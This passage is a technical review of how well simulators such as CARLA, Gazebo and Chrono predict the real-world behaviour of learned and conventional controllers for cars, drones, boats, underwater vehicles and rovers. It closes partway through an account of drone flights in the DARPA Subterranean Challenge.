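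For the real tests, Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose a low reverse speed at which CARLA predicted the turn could succeed. Their table lists two runs with the Mini Cooper S in an open parking lot.

| Measure | Real run 1 | Real run 2 | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 1.55 m/s² | 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
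| Peak yaw rate | 40.0°/s | 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak roll | 2.63° | 1.94° | 0.246° |

Both runs completed the turn, which is encouraging for the simulator's prediction at that speed. The close match in peak sideslip, 87.6 degrees on the real car and about 85 degrees in simulation, is weaker evidence than it looks. The real car had no sideslip sensor, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues calculated sideslip from the change of heading, assuming the direction of travel stayed nearly constant. By that calculation, any car that turns through 180 degrees reaches a sideslip of about 90 degrees halfway through, regardless of how its tyres behave.

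The real runs were also much slower, with a peak speed of 5.6 m/s compared with 12.8 m/s in a separate set of 98 simulated runs under the training conditions. Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that yaw rate transfers once it is adjusted for speed, but neither of the two real runs is close to the adjusted figure. The peak yaw rate in the 98 simulated runs was 208 degrees per second, which scales to 91 at the real car's speed. The real runs peaked at 40.0 and 127.8, a threefold difference between them. The plot that overlays real and simulated runs compresses the real rotation to 1.5 seconds and rescales its yaw rate, so similar curves there do not demonstrate similar timing.

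The real car's lower speed could explain part of the difference in lateral acceleration, which grows with the square of speed on a given path. It cannot explain why the simulated average of 17 m/s² is almost twice what tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.9 can provide. It also cannot explain why the simulated car leaned about a tenth as much as the real one, since harder cornering should make a car lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

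The usual remedy is a better vehicle model. *R-CARLA*, an extension of CARLA for autonomous racing, lets users replace the vehicle dynamics model while keeping the simulated sensors. More real J-turns would also be needed, including some at settings where the simulator predicts failure. Both real runs used settings where it predicted success, so they provide no evidence about whether the hundreds of simulated failures would occur on a real car.

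## Controllers trained in simulation and run on real cars unchanged

An engineer who tunes a Stanley controller in simulation adjusts a few gains in a formula, while a learned controller is a neural network with many thousands of weights. If the network trains entirely in simulation, all its weights depend on the simulator, so a modelling error can change how the vehicle drives as well as how well it scores. Zero-shot transfer means running such a controller on hardware without further training.

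### Why reinforcement learning needs a simulator

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the controller, also called a policy, receives measurements, issues a command and gets a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to increase the total reward. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to race an F1TENTH car. The reward at each step was the distance gained along the track, or −1 if the car left it. The early attempts would have wrecked a real car. Training took 120 million steps of 0.05 seconds, equivalent to 69 days of continuous driving, spread over 400 simulated cars.

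Training searches for the policy with the highest simulated score. That score is the policy's real ability plus the simulator's error, so the search favours policies whose simulated scores are too high. Suppose 100 policies drive equally well on a real car, and the simulator's errors scatter their scores with a standard deviation of 5%. The top score will then overstate that policy's ability by about 12.5% on average. Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues call this simulation-optimisation bias in *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (2022). The indoor robots that learned to slide along simulated walls are an example.

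Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, use the term "performance flip" for a policy that ranks first in simulation but does worse than its rivals on hardware. Czechmanowski and colleagues saw a milder version with two policies that earned about the same reward in simulation. One set the wheel speed directly, while the other set how fast the wheel speed changed, up to 5 m/s². On the real car, the policy that set wheel speed directly often left the track by more than 20 cm and could not complete 10 laps without crashing. This may be because the simulated motor approached the commanded speed at a rate proportional to the remaining difference, with no torque limit, so it could follow sudden jumps that a real motor cannot.

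### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulator's parameters during training so that no single set of errors is worth exploiting. The training algorithm maximises the average reward over the sampled simulators:

J(θ) = E_ξ[R(θ, ξ)] ≈ (1/N)·ΣR(θ, ξᵢ),

where θ stands for the network's weights, ξ for one set of parameters such as mass and friction, R for the total reward in a simulator with those parameters, and N for the number of samples.

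Training across simulators with different friction makes a policy more cautious. The highest speed at which a car can take a bend is √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is gravity and r is the bend's radius. If friction varies with a standard deviation of 2%, a policy that can handle friction two standard deviations below normal has to corner 2% slower. With a standard deviation of 10%, it has to corner about 11% slower. Training for the highest average score still allows some failures. A fast policy that scores 110 points in 95% of the simulators and zero in the rest averages 104.5, so training selects it over a policy that always scores 100.

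Czechmanowski and colleagues compared no randomisation with randomisation at standard deviations of 2%, 5% and 10%, and tested each setting over 20 laps. As they randomised friction more, laps tended to get slower and the car strayed less beyond the track edge. When they randomised every parameter of the vehicle model, laps were slower and the car strayed more than when they randomised friction alone. They chose a 2% variation in friction, and concluded that randomisation cannot fully compensate for an inaccurate model.

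Buitenweg's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real* (2025), compares controllers trained with and without random weather in the simulated images. The controllers learned in CARLA to steer by camera at constant speed, then drove a Duckiebot, a small robot that follows lanes in a model town. Eight colour and greyscale controllers trained with random weather and eight matching ones trained without it, and each attempted ten laps on the robot. Those trained with random weather completed 34% of their laps on average, compared with 16% for the others, but did better in only six of the eight pairs. They also trained for twice as many steps, which may account for part of the difference.

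In CARLA, however, controllers did worse with randomisation. All eight without it completed every lap, while three of the eight with it did not. An engineer who looked only at these results would have dropped randomisation, even though it helped on the robot.

Transfer can improve beyond what domain randomisation alone achieves. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a Duckiebot policy trained under the guidance of a domain-randomised teacher outperformed that teacher in simulation and on the robot.

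### Fitted corrections and delay

Another remedy is to measure what the simulator gets wrong and add a correction. A residual model g predicts the part of the motion that the original model f misses:

s_next = f(s, a) + g(s, a),

where s is the vehicle's state and a is the command. Engineers fit g to the differences between recorded and predicted motion. The correction is reliable only in conditions that the recordings cover, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors elsewhere.

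Czechmanowski and colleagues used system identification to fit the whole vehicle model, including the lag in the steering and motor, to 36 minutes of human driving. They then removed that lag from the simulator and trained another policy. This tested a fitted actuator model rather than a residual model, but it shows how much omitting part of the dynamics can hurt performance.

| Driver on the real car, 20 laps | Fastest clean lap | Average lap |
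|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the actuator lag | 5.56 s | 5.77 s |
| Policy trained without it | 6.43 s | 6.79 s |
| Model predictive control | 5.64 s | 5.80 s |
| Expert human driver | 5.85 s | 5.94 s |

The policy trained without the lag steered too late, which made its average lap 18% slower. The policy trained with the lag learned to steer earlier. It beat MPC by an average of only 0.04 seconds, too little to separate from the variation between laps, but it was clearly faster than the human driver. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position, and training and testing used the same 17 m track, so the result provides little evidence about perception or unfamiliar tracks.

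*RLPP* (2025) applied the residual idea to the controller instead of the simulator. A learned policy added corrections to the commands of a pure pursuit controller on a scale racing car. Over ten laps, the combined controller averaged 13.89 seconds per lap on the car and 13.60 in simulation, a gap of 2.1%. Pure pursuit alone averaged 14.95 and 14.35 seconds, a gap of 4.0%. The learned correction therefore did not make the controller transfer less well, perhaps because pure pursuit still did most of the steering.

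Delay also changes what a policy needs to know. If commands take 0.2 seconds to act and the policy issues one every 0.05 seconds, four commands are always on their way. Two cars with the same position and speed will move differently if their pending commands differ. The policy's input therefore has to include the recent commands:

input = (s_t, a_(t−1), …, a_(t−d)),

where d is the delay in steps. Czechmanowski and colleagues gave their policy the previous commands along with the measured steering angle and wheel speed.

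A controller trained in simulation can run unchanged on a real car only if the computing delay in training resembles the real one. Maghsoumi and Fallah point out that system identification and domain randomisation, as engineers usually apply them, do not address computing time. The delay on a real computer also varies, and in racing the rare long delays often matter more than the average. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend reporting the whole distribution of delays and testing how quickly performance worsens as the delay grows.

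### From Gazebo to Duckiebots

Developers can separate perception from control so that the learned policy never receives simulated images. In *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Li and Okhrin (2023) trained an agent this way for lane following and overtaking. An image-processing program found the lane markings and calculated the robot's sideways offset and heading error. The policy received those numbers, the robot's speed, its previous commands and the time to collision with any robot ahead. They trained it in Gazebo on a simple circular track. To move it to a real Duckiebot, they changed only the settings of the image-processing program.

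They compared it with two other learned controllers on lane following. One kept the same type of policy but used a neural network to estimate the offset and heading. The other was end-to-end, with a single network turning camera images directly into commands. All three scored similarly in simulation. Across six real set-ups with different lane colours and widths, the original design never left the road, while the version with the neural-network estimator left it 14 times and the end-to-end version 24 times.

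The end-to-end result supports separating perception from control, but the 14 failures show that separation is not enough. The controller in those 14 cases also had a separate perception module, which gave poor estimates in positions that were rare in its training images. How well the perception method works on real images matters at least as much as whether it is separate from control.

In further tests with three robots, the agent drove up to 65% faster than a PID controller and left the road only once. Li and Okhrin measured its position in the real lane with the same image-processing program that guided it. In simulation, that program was typically off by 5 to 7 cm in a 23 cm lane, so the accuracy figures for the real robots are rough.

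Overtaking succeeded in 91–95% of simulated attempts on three maps. The real robot drove around three parked robots and passed a slower moving one on each test track, but Li and Okhrin report trajectories for these runs, not a success rate. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) scored each attempt as a success or failure. The car started 2 to 3 m behind a competitor and had one lap to pass, and a crash or a lap without a pass counted as a failure.

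Li and Okhrin also tried an older robot whose images arrived about 0.2 seconds late. At 0.4 m/s it travelled 8 cm in that time, about a third of the lane's width. Their agent struggled in sharp turns but usually recovered, while the other two learned controllers could not get round a single curve.

The agent's network had a memory of recent inputs. Versions without memory earned almost no reward in simulation after 1.5 million steps, so Li and Okhrin did not test them on hardware. They explain that the distance to another robot can be the same at different stages of overtaking, so the agent needs memory to tell the stages apart. The versions without memory still received the previous command, so the comparison does not show how much past commands help the agent handle delay.

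### One Chrono model, two outcomes

Zhang, Caldararu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transferability for the Control of a Scale Autonomous Vehicle*, relied on an accurate simulator and deliberately left out domain randomisation. They used imitation learning to train a network to copy the commands of a person or an MPC controller driving a simulated car in Chrono. The car drove along a straight line and around circles with radii of 2, 5 and 25 m. The network learned to map errors in position, heading and speed to steering and throttle commands. Collecting the data and training the network took minutes.

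*An Overview of a Framework for Designing Robot Autonomy Stacks in Simulation* (Hansen, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2023) describes the real vehicle's platform as a 1:6-scale car with a model in Chrono. The simulated and real cars run the same software in the same container, which removes one common source of differences between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested four networks, one for each combination of two teachers and constant or varying speed. The course was a loop of about 34 by 72 m on a parking deck, with a wavy section that was not used in training. After the initial runs, they repeated each test five times. All four networks followed the course at 1 to 2 m/s, and their tracking errors differed little between simulation and reality. The steering commands differed more, probably because the real surface sloped for drainage and the steering had some play. The real car also covered a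 narrower range of speeds than the simulated one.

The MPC controller used as the teacher had performed much worse on the real car than in the simulator where the team tuned it. A network trained to copy it then transferred well, although both were simulated with the same Chrono model. The network's success shows that it tolerated the simulator's errors, but it doesn't establish that Chrono can reliably predict how other controllers will perform on that car.

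### A full-size car in successive stages

Voogd and colleagues trained a steering controller for the SimRod, a small electric car. It set how fast the steering angle changed, while a conventional controller handled speed. They compared three policies:

- **Simple model, real paths**: trained on the kinematic single-track model, with reference paths that included some logged from the real car.
- **Detailed model, real paths**: trained on a vehicle model with 15 degrees of freedom and the same kind of paths.
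- **Detailed model, virtual paths**: trained on the detailed model with computer-generated paths only.

The policies were trained on a simulated car whose mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness were randomised. They then went through a fully simulated stage and a hardware-in-the-loop stage with the real car's embedded computer before driving the car itself in a closed parking lot.

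| Policy | Average path error in simulation | Average path error on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model, real paths | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Detailed model, real paths | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |
| Detailed model, virtual paths | 62.1 cm | 52.5 cm |

The policy trained on the simple model was the best in simulation but not on the car. The two columns cover different sets of paths, but comparing real and simulated error on the same path also shows that this policy transferred less well. On the three paths it drove on the car, its error was 1.6 to 4.8 times its simulated error. For the detailed-model policy with real paths, the ratio was 1.1 to 1.6. The real-car evidence is thin, with only three or four paths per policy, and on one path the simple-model policy was slightly more accurate.

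Voogd and colleagues tested all three policies in the detailed simulator, so the wrong ranking came from their better model. Training with the same model produced the controller that worked best on the real car. A simulator can evidently be good enough for training controllers but unreliable for choosing between them.

Replacing the detailed model with the simple one raised the error on the real car from 35 to 49 cm, and leaving out the real paths instead raised it to 52.5 cm. Training with the detailed model took almost 12 hours per 100,000 steps, compared with 42 minutes for the simple one.

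### Checking a policy in a second simulator

A policy that exploits one simulator's errors should do worse in another simulator with different errors. Engineers can therefore run the policy in a second simulator as an easy check before a real test, although this won't reveal errors that both simulators share, such as leaving out the steering delay.

Buitenweg tested this idea with 20 controllers trained in CARLA. Each drove in CARLA, then in Gym-Duckietown, a simpler simulator of the model town, and finally on the Duckiebot. In CARLA, 17 of the 20 completed every lap, so the scores there could not distinguish good controllers from bad ones. The average completion rate was 97% in CARLA and 31% both in Gym-Duckietown and on the Duckiebot. One controller that struggled with right turns in Gym-Duckietown also struggled with them on the Duckiebot.

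| Camera input | Controllers | Correlation between Gym-Duckietown and the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 8 | 0.80 |
| Greyscale | 8 | 0.41 |
| Segmented into lane, markings and background | 4 | 0.89 |

These correlations are sensitive to single results. Removing the best colour controller lowers the correlation of 0.80 to 0.53. Three of the four segmentation controllers completed 5 of 10 real laps and the other completed 6, so the correlation of 0.89 depends on a single lap. Across all 20 controllers the correlation is 0.76, which is better evidence that the second simulator can filter out weak controllers.

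Gym-Duckietown was less dependable for controllers trained in it. One greyscale controller completed 84% of its laps there but only 10% on the robot. The second simulator must not be used for training, or the policy may exploit its errors as well. Duckietown's summary of the thesis, *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles*, repeats Buitenweg's conclusion that the method does not remove the need for real tests.

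A more realistic second simulator can also be too optimistic. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for several cars sharing a road, in a simulator that used a kinematic model with instant steering. They ran the policies in that simulator, in a "digital twin" fitted to recordings of the real vehicles, and on 1:18-scale cars. In each environment, they ran every combination of three policies and three starting arrangements three times, for a total of 27 runs of 18 seconds each.

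| Measure | Training simulator | Digital twin | Real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
| Distance driven outside the lane per 100 m | 46.0 m | 38.8 m | 41.1 m |
| Average distance from the lane's centre | 5.0 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

The digital twin produced many collisions that the training simulator had not, but the collision rate in reality was still about twice the twin's. This difference is uncertain because collisions varied so much between runs. The cars stayed in their lanes better in the twin and in reality than in the training simulator because both used an extra MPC controller to smooth the policy's commands, so part of the gap between the training simulator and reality came from a difference in software.

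How closely simulation matches reality also depends on what is measured. *RLPP*'s simulated lap times were within about 4% of the real ones, while the training simulator of Beerwerth and colleagues underestimated collisions by a factor of 12. The track and the car's speed determine most of a lap time, but a collision can depend on a few centimetres or a fraction of a second.

### What a successful demonstration proves

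A successful transfer shows that one controller worked under the test conditions. It is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate if the controller was likely to succeed even with an inaccurate one. Suppose a controller has a 90% chance of working on hardware if the simulator is accurate and a 30% chance if it is not. One success triples the odds that the simulator is accurate. But if a team tries five independent designs and publishes whichever works, there is an 83% chance that at least one will work even if the simulator is inaccurate, so the published success raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2.

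Teams also choose their test conditions. Beerwerth and colleagues report that early trials with five real cars led to frequent collisions and repeated manual intervention, so they limited the evaluation to three. That was a reasonable way to get repeatable runs, but the published collision rate applies only to the easier three-car case.

Most recent demonstrations use small vehicles. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined domain randomisation with fast parallel simulation to train a 1:10-scale car to drift in circles, change direction mid-drift and follow curved paths. The policy in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) raced a car of the same scale on unfamiliar tracks without a map. Both tasks are demanding, and drifting takes tyres past the point where simple models work.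 *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) ran a CARLA-trained policy on a real full-size car, and describes zero-shot deployment on such vehicles as very limited for policies that use large pre-trained models.

To validate a simulator as a test, a team would need to run several controllers on hardware, including some that do badly in simulation, and report every result. In *One Phase Is Enough* (2026), a study of robot arms with 20 real trials per policy and object, methods that differed only modestly in simulation performed very differently on hardware. Among the driving studies, Buitenweg's comes closest to this kind of validation, because many of its 20 controllers failed on the robot. However, each controller drove only ten laps, so one lap changes its score by 10 percentage points.

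## Field trials of drones, boats, underwater vehicles and rovers

Unlike a road, air and water move and loose soil gives way under a wheel, so simulators for drones, boats and rovers have to model the surroundings as well as the vehicle. Their predictions are also harder to check than those for cars, because engineers cannot repeat a gust or a current on demand.

### Forces from air and water

A rotor's thrust grows roughly with the square of its speed:

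T = kω²,

where ω is the rotor speed and k is a constant for the motor and propeller. In *Learning Agile Flights through Narrow Gaps with Varying Angles using Onboard Sensing* (2023), the drone simulated in Gazebo had a mass of 0.9 kg and a k of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so each of its four rotors had to turn at 384 rad/s (about 3,700 revolutions a minute) to hover. If a real drone's k were 10% lower, the same rotor speeds would let it fall with an acceleration of about 1 m/s² until the controller sped them up. Feedback corrects this easily in a hover, but the real drone then has less spare thrust for a sharp climb.

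Drag depends on speed relative to the air, so hovering in a 5 m/s wind takes the same tilt as flying at 5 m/s in still air. RotorS, an add-on for Gazebo, models the rotors in more detail than many training simulators do. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019) used RotorS to check controllers trained in its own simpler simulator. It then tested them on the Crazyflie 2.0, a drone small enough to fly safely near people, before moving on to larger ones.

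Most underwater simulators use a model by the Norwegian engineer Thor Fossen. In the notation of *Underwater Robotic Simulators Review for Autonomous System Development* (2025), it is

(M_RB + M_A)·dv/dt + (C_RB + C_A)v + D(v)v + g(η) = τ,

where v is velocity, M_RB the vehicle's own mass and inertia, and τ the force from its thrusters. The C terms arise when the vehicle turns, and g(η) covers gravity and buoyancy. M_A is the added mass, which represents the water that the vehicle has to accelerate along with itself. D(v)v is the damping, or water resistance.

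For motion in one direction, Gazebo's hydrodynamics plug-in computes damping as

F = −(d₁ + d₂|v_r|)v_r, with v_r = v − v_current,

where d₁ and d₂ are the linear and quadratic coefficients. An example in Gazebo's tutorials, based on the torpedo-shaped vehicle Tethys, sets d₁ to zero and d₂ to 6.2 for forward motion and 601 for sideways motion. At 1 m/s in still water the drag is 6.2 N. Holding that speed over the seabed against a 0.5 m/s current raises it to 14 N, and a current of the same strength from the side pushes with 150 N.

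Added mass can make a simulation unstable. Poubel, Hamilton and Anderson, in *Fluid Added Mass Proposal*, explain that Gazebo's plug-in estimated this force from the acceleration in the previous time step. For a vehicle of mass m and added mass m_A under a force F, that gives

a_new = (F − m_A·a_old)/m,

so any error in the acceleration changes sign and grows by a factor of m_A/m at each step. If the added mass is 1.5 times the vehicle's own, the error grows 58-fold in ten steps. With DART, Gazebo can now include the added mass in the vehicle's inertia, which removes the problem.

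Accurate coefficients are harder to obtain than accurate equations. Gazebo does not simulate the flow of water around the hull, so users have to supply the coefficients themselves. *Design and Experiments with LoCO AUV* (2020) describes a Gazebo model of a low-cost underwater vehicle that used thrust data from the manufacturer, but nobody had yet measured the drag for vertical, sideways or turning motion. Gazebo's own tutorial shows that a simulated vehicle with too little damping coasts past its 1 m target.

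Even measured values for damping and added mass vary. *Marinarium* (2026) describes them as hard to identify because they depend on speed and operating conditions, and calls models with one fixed set of values unreliable. For *AQUAACT* (2026), researchers fitted these values to a real BlueROV2 underwater robot, found that they differed slightly between runs, and kept the range of values. The model in *ASTRA* (2026) draws on 29 field recordings of a BlueBoat.

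### From flight code to flight

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilots, the programs that keep a drone stable and fly it along a route. Engineers usually test them first in software-in-the-loop simulation with Gazebo, then in hardware-in-the-loop simulation on the drone's own flight computer, and finally in flight. The 2019 survey *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* lists Gazebo as supporting both types of simulation for both autopilots.

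In the narrow-gap study, researchers tested a learned drone controller with PX4 in Gazebo before using it in real flight. The controller had been trained in another simulator at a different command rate, so they rescaled its outputs for Gazebo and used the same scaling in flight.

Some of the clearest comparisons between simulated and logged flights come from simulators other than Gazebo. *AirSim* (2017) compared the paths of a real quadcopter and its simulated copy around a circle and a square. The Hausdorff distance between the paths, which is the greatest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other, was 1.47 m for the circle and 0.65 m for the square. This measure ignores timing, so it would be zero for two drones that flew the same path two seconds apart.

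*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.652 between position errors in the Flightmare simulator and in real flight. The researchers conclude that the simulator reproduces real dynamics reasonably well, but the evidence is modest, since the simulated errors account for about 43% of the variation in the real ones. The drone flew its 1 m circle at three speeds, with lateral accelerations from 0.6 to 4.4 m/s². If errors grow with speed both in simulation and in flight, even a crude simulator will show some correlation.

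Errors in a drone's estimate of its own position can also go unnoticed in a real flight log, which contains only the estimate unless position is measured independently. For *ROScopter* (2026), a team flew the same autopilot with identical gains in a windless simulation and in mild real wind, and it completed a simple route in both. In simulation, where the true position is known, the estimate was typically 1.72 m off.

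Researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague have given different accounts of how closely Gazebo matches real flight. *The MRS UAV System* (2020), on their drone software, reports "only a minimal" difference. *Deployment of Reliable Visual Inertial Odometry Approaches for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) uses the same system but notes that Gazebo's camera images lack motion blur and the effects of poor light. It recommends using the simulator to reject settings that perform badly even in favourable conditions, and real flights to judge the rest. The two accounts are compatible if the first is about motion and the second about vision, but the group's competition flights also revealed differences in the motion sensors.

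### A boat that collects floating waste

*Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) provides one of the most complete comparisons between Gazebo and the field. The boat, a 1.35 m long Kingfisher catamaran, catches floating bottles in a net between its hulls. The researchers trained a controller to set the power of its two thrusters, running Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot-training software, for about ten minutes with mild domain randomisation. They then tested the controller in Gazebo, which has separate physics code, and on the water.

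They gave Gazebo measured damping coefficients and a thrust curve, which they measured by holding the boat still and recording the force at each command. Preliminary tests had also shown that the actual thrust didn't match the commanded thrust. They probed the signals to the motors and found that the boat's proprietary microcontroller limits how fast the thrust can change. Thrust takes up to 2 seconds to go from full reverse to full forward, and up to 4 seconds to go there and back, so faster corrections arrive late and weakened. They added this limit to both simulators.

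The matched runs covered 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, giving 210 simulated and 210 field trials. Both sets used calculated target positions instead of the camera, so differences between them came mainly from the boat's motion. A trial succeeded if the boat passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach.

| Condition | Success, Gazebo | Success, field | Average miss, Gazebo | Average miss, field |
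|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added disturbance | 100% | 100% | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| Right thruster commands halved | 100% | 93% | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| Weak thruster, off-centre load and noisy target position | 100% | 100% | 4 cm | 7 cm |
| Controller trained without the thrust limit | 93% | 73% | 7 cm | 12 cm |
| The same, with position data 0.1 s late | 67% | 60% | 12 cm | 15 cm |

The average miss was larger in the field than in simulation in 13 of the 14 conditions, often by a factor of two. The success rates still agreed in most conditions, because misses of 2 cm and 4 cm are both within the 15 cm threshold for success. They differed most for the controller trained without the thrust limit, whose misses were closer to that threshold.

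That controller also made the boat weave. In both Gazebo and the field, the boat turned about 2.2 radians more than necessary on each approach, compared with 0.2 for the controller trained with the limit. Gazebo showed this fault only because the researchers had already measured the limit on the real boat and added it to the simulation.

Batista and colleagues define the gap between simulation and reality as

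G = (1/n)·Σ|Ψ_sim − Ψ_real|,

where Ψ is a score, such as the miss distance, and n is the number of matched experiments. The gaps they publish for each condition equal the difference between the two averages. If the boat missed one target by 2 cm more in the field and another by 2 cm less, the errors would cancel, so the published gaps may understate how much individual approaches differed.

Gazebo also underestimated the effort of carrying a load. With a 5.2 kg weight off-centre, the real boat used 15% more thruster effort per metre than the simulated boat, although the simulated boat carried slightly more extra weight and had 50% more quadratic damping. This difference matters for estimating battery life as the net fills.

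In Gazebo, the bottle-collecting boat reached all 100 stationary targets in 25 minutes. In five field runs with the real camera, it caught 35 of 40 bottles by itself. Wind pushed the other five bottles out of the search area, and the researchers had to steer the boat to them by remote control. The boat's software kept no memory of bottles that left the camera's view, which matters much more when the bottles drift.

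The controller handled more drift than it was trained on. In training, the largest simulated force along the boat's length was 0.3 N, which could move the boat at no more than about 0.13 m/s given its damping. The real boat drifted at up to 0.29 m/s with its motors off.

### The Iver3 in two Indiana lakes

Gazebo had a much smaller role in *An Adaptive Fixed-Time Line-of-Sight Guidance Scheme for 3D Path Following* (2026), in which Yang, Chavez-Galaviz and Mahmoudian compared three ways of steering an underwater vehicle towards a point ahead on its path while correcting for currents. The first was a conventional adaptive method. The second was a "fixed-time" method designed to bring the error close to zero within a set time, and the third added a variable look-ahead distance to the second.

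The researchers used Gazebo to check that the programs on the Iver3, a 2.16 m long torpedo-shaped vehicle, communicated properly and followed the mission logic. They gave no accuracy figures for these runs and tuned the heading and depth controllers later, during the lake trials. Their simulated accuracy figures come from the Marine Systems Simulator and are for a different vehicle, the REMUS-100. The lake trials therefore provide no evidence about how accurately Gazebo predicts the Iver3's motion.

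| Steering method | Simulated REMUS-100, straight path | Simulated REMUS-100, curved path | Iver3, windier day | Iver3, calmer day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional adaptive | 0.81 m | 3.40 m | 4.49 m | 1.32 m |
| Fixed-time | 0.47 m | 1.67 m | 1.96 m | 1.16 m |
| Fixed-time, variable look-ahead | 0.44 m | 1.04 m | 2.68 m | 1.25 m |

The table gives sideways errors, as RMS values for the simulation and averages for the lake. The conventional method came last everywhere, but the method that did best in simulation came second in the lake. A change of settings could explain the drop. In simulation, its look-ahead distance varied from 10 to 30 m while the other methods used a fixed 20 m, so it could steer more sharply than they did. In the lake, its look-ahead distance varied from 30 to 50 m while the others used a fixed 30 m, so it could only steer as sharply as they did or more gently.

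The reported improvements also need careful interpretation. Yang and colleagues report that fixed-time guidance reduced the average field error by 56.35% on straight paths and 27.59% on curved ones. But the first figure matches the fall in sideways error on the windier day, from 4.49 to 1.96 m. The second matches that day's fall in depth error, from 0.29 to 0.21 m, for the variable look-ahead version. On the calmer day, the fixed-time method reduced sideways error by only 12%.

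On the windier day, waves also made the GPS unreliable. The Iver3 estimates its position underwater from its speed and heading and corrects the estimate by GPS at the surface, so the unreliable readings made its estimated position jump. The fixed-time methods reacted to these jumps as they would to real deviations, and overcorrected. The simulation had included currents and waves but, as described, no such jumps.

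### Wheels on loose soil

A wheel on loose soil has to push some of the soil backwards to move forwards. Engineers measure the lost motion as slip,

s = 1 − v/(ωr),

where v is the rover's speed, ω the wheel's turning rate and r its radius. If the wheel rims move at 5 cm/s and the slip is 0.6, the rover advances at only 2 cm/s. Simple Coulomb friction cannot reproduce this gradual loss. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, an all-wheel-drive rover creeping up a 20-degree slope would not slip at all.

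NASA's SLOPE laboratory measured slip on ramps of different angles with MGRU3, a one-sixth-scale model of the VIPER lunar rover. *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation* (2025) compared those measurements with a soil model in Chrono. To save computing time, the simulation used one wheel carrying a quarter of the rover's mass. Earlier work had found single-wheel results representative of the whole rover, but on a slope each lower wheel carries more than a quarter of the load.

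The time needed to simulate soil limits how much testing engineers can do. *Using high-fidelity discrete element simulation to calibrate an expeditious terramechanics model* (2024) reports that a 10-second rover test took 20 seconds to simulate with a simplified soil model and 10,000 seconds with individually simulated grains. At the slower rate, simulating an hour's drive would take about six weeks. The researchers therefore used the detailed model to calibrate the simplified one.

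Slip figures from different studies are not always comparable. *Advance Simulation Method for Wheel-Terrain Interactions of Space Rovers* (2023) reports the measured pull and sinkage of a wheel from the Emirati Rashid rover at slip ratios up to 0.75. It calculates slip by dividing the lost speed by the rover's speed instead of the wheel's, so its 0.75 corresponds to 0.43 in the formula above.

Wheels can also slide too much in simulation. The Husky, a four-wheeled robot, turns by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds, which drags the tyres sideways. In *Dynamic Modeling and Simulation of a Four-wheel Skid-Steer Mobile Robot* (2021), the Gazebo model skidded excessively and strayed from the real robot's path in all three manoeuvres. A second model, given the same inputs, stayed close to the path. The researchers had calibrated this model using measurements of the real robot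 driving in a circle, so its advantage may come as much from those measurements as from its equations.

### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground buildings for objects such as backpacks and phones. The challenge had a physical contest and a virtual one in Gazebo, and both ended in September 2021. The Czech-led team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB entered both finals with the same type of drone. According to the team's account in *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), one of the eight virtual worlds was a model of the physical course in Kentucky.

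| Team | Four worlds built from practice pieces | Four other worlds | Of these, the copy of the physical course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamo | 165 | 58 | 14 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 151 | 64 | 17 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 138 | 74 | 20 |

Each score is the total from three runs per world. All three teams did much better in worlds built from pieces they had practised on, and their ranking reversed in the other worlds. A controller or search strategy can evidently become too specialised to a simulator's scenery as well as its physics.

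In the physical final, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB placed above Coordinated Robotics, the reverse of their order in the virtual copy. The two runs were not matched, however, because the physical teams had different robots and a human operator, while the virtual robots were fully autonomous.

The flights show more clearly what the simulation left out. One simulated drone flew 3,560 m in a single run in a larger world. CTU-CRAS-NORLAB's three real drones flew 492 m between them, and none finished its mission as planned:

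- **Red** flew 69 m and hit a walking robot. The team had used a collision-avoidance program in the virtual contest but left it off in the physical one, for fear that robots would block each other in narrow passages.
- **Green** flew 119 m and hit a metal rod. Its lidar had detected thin obstacles, but later rays that passed them and reached the wall behind erased them from the map.
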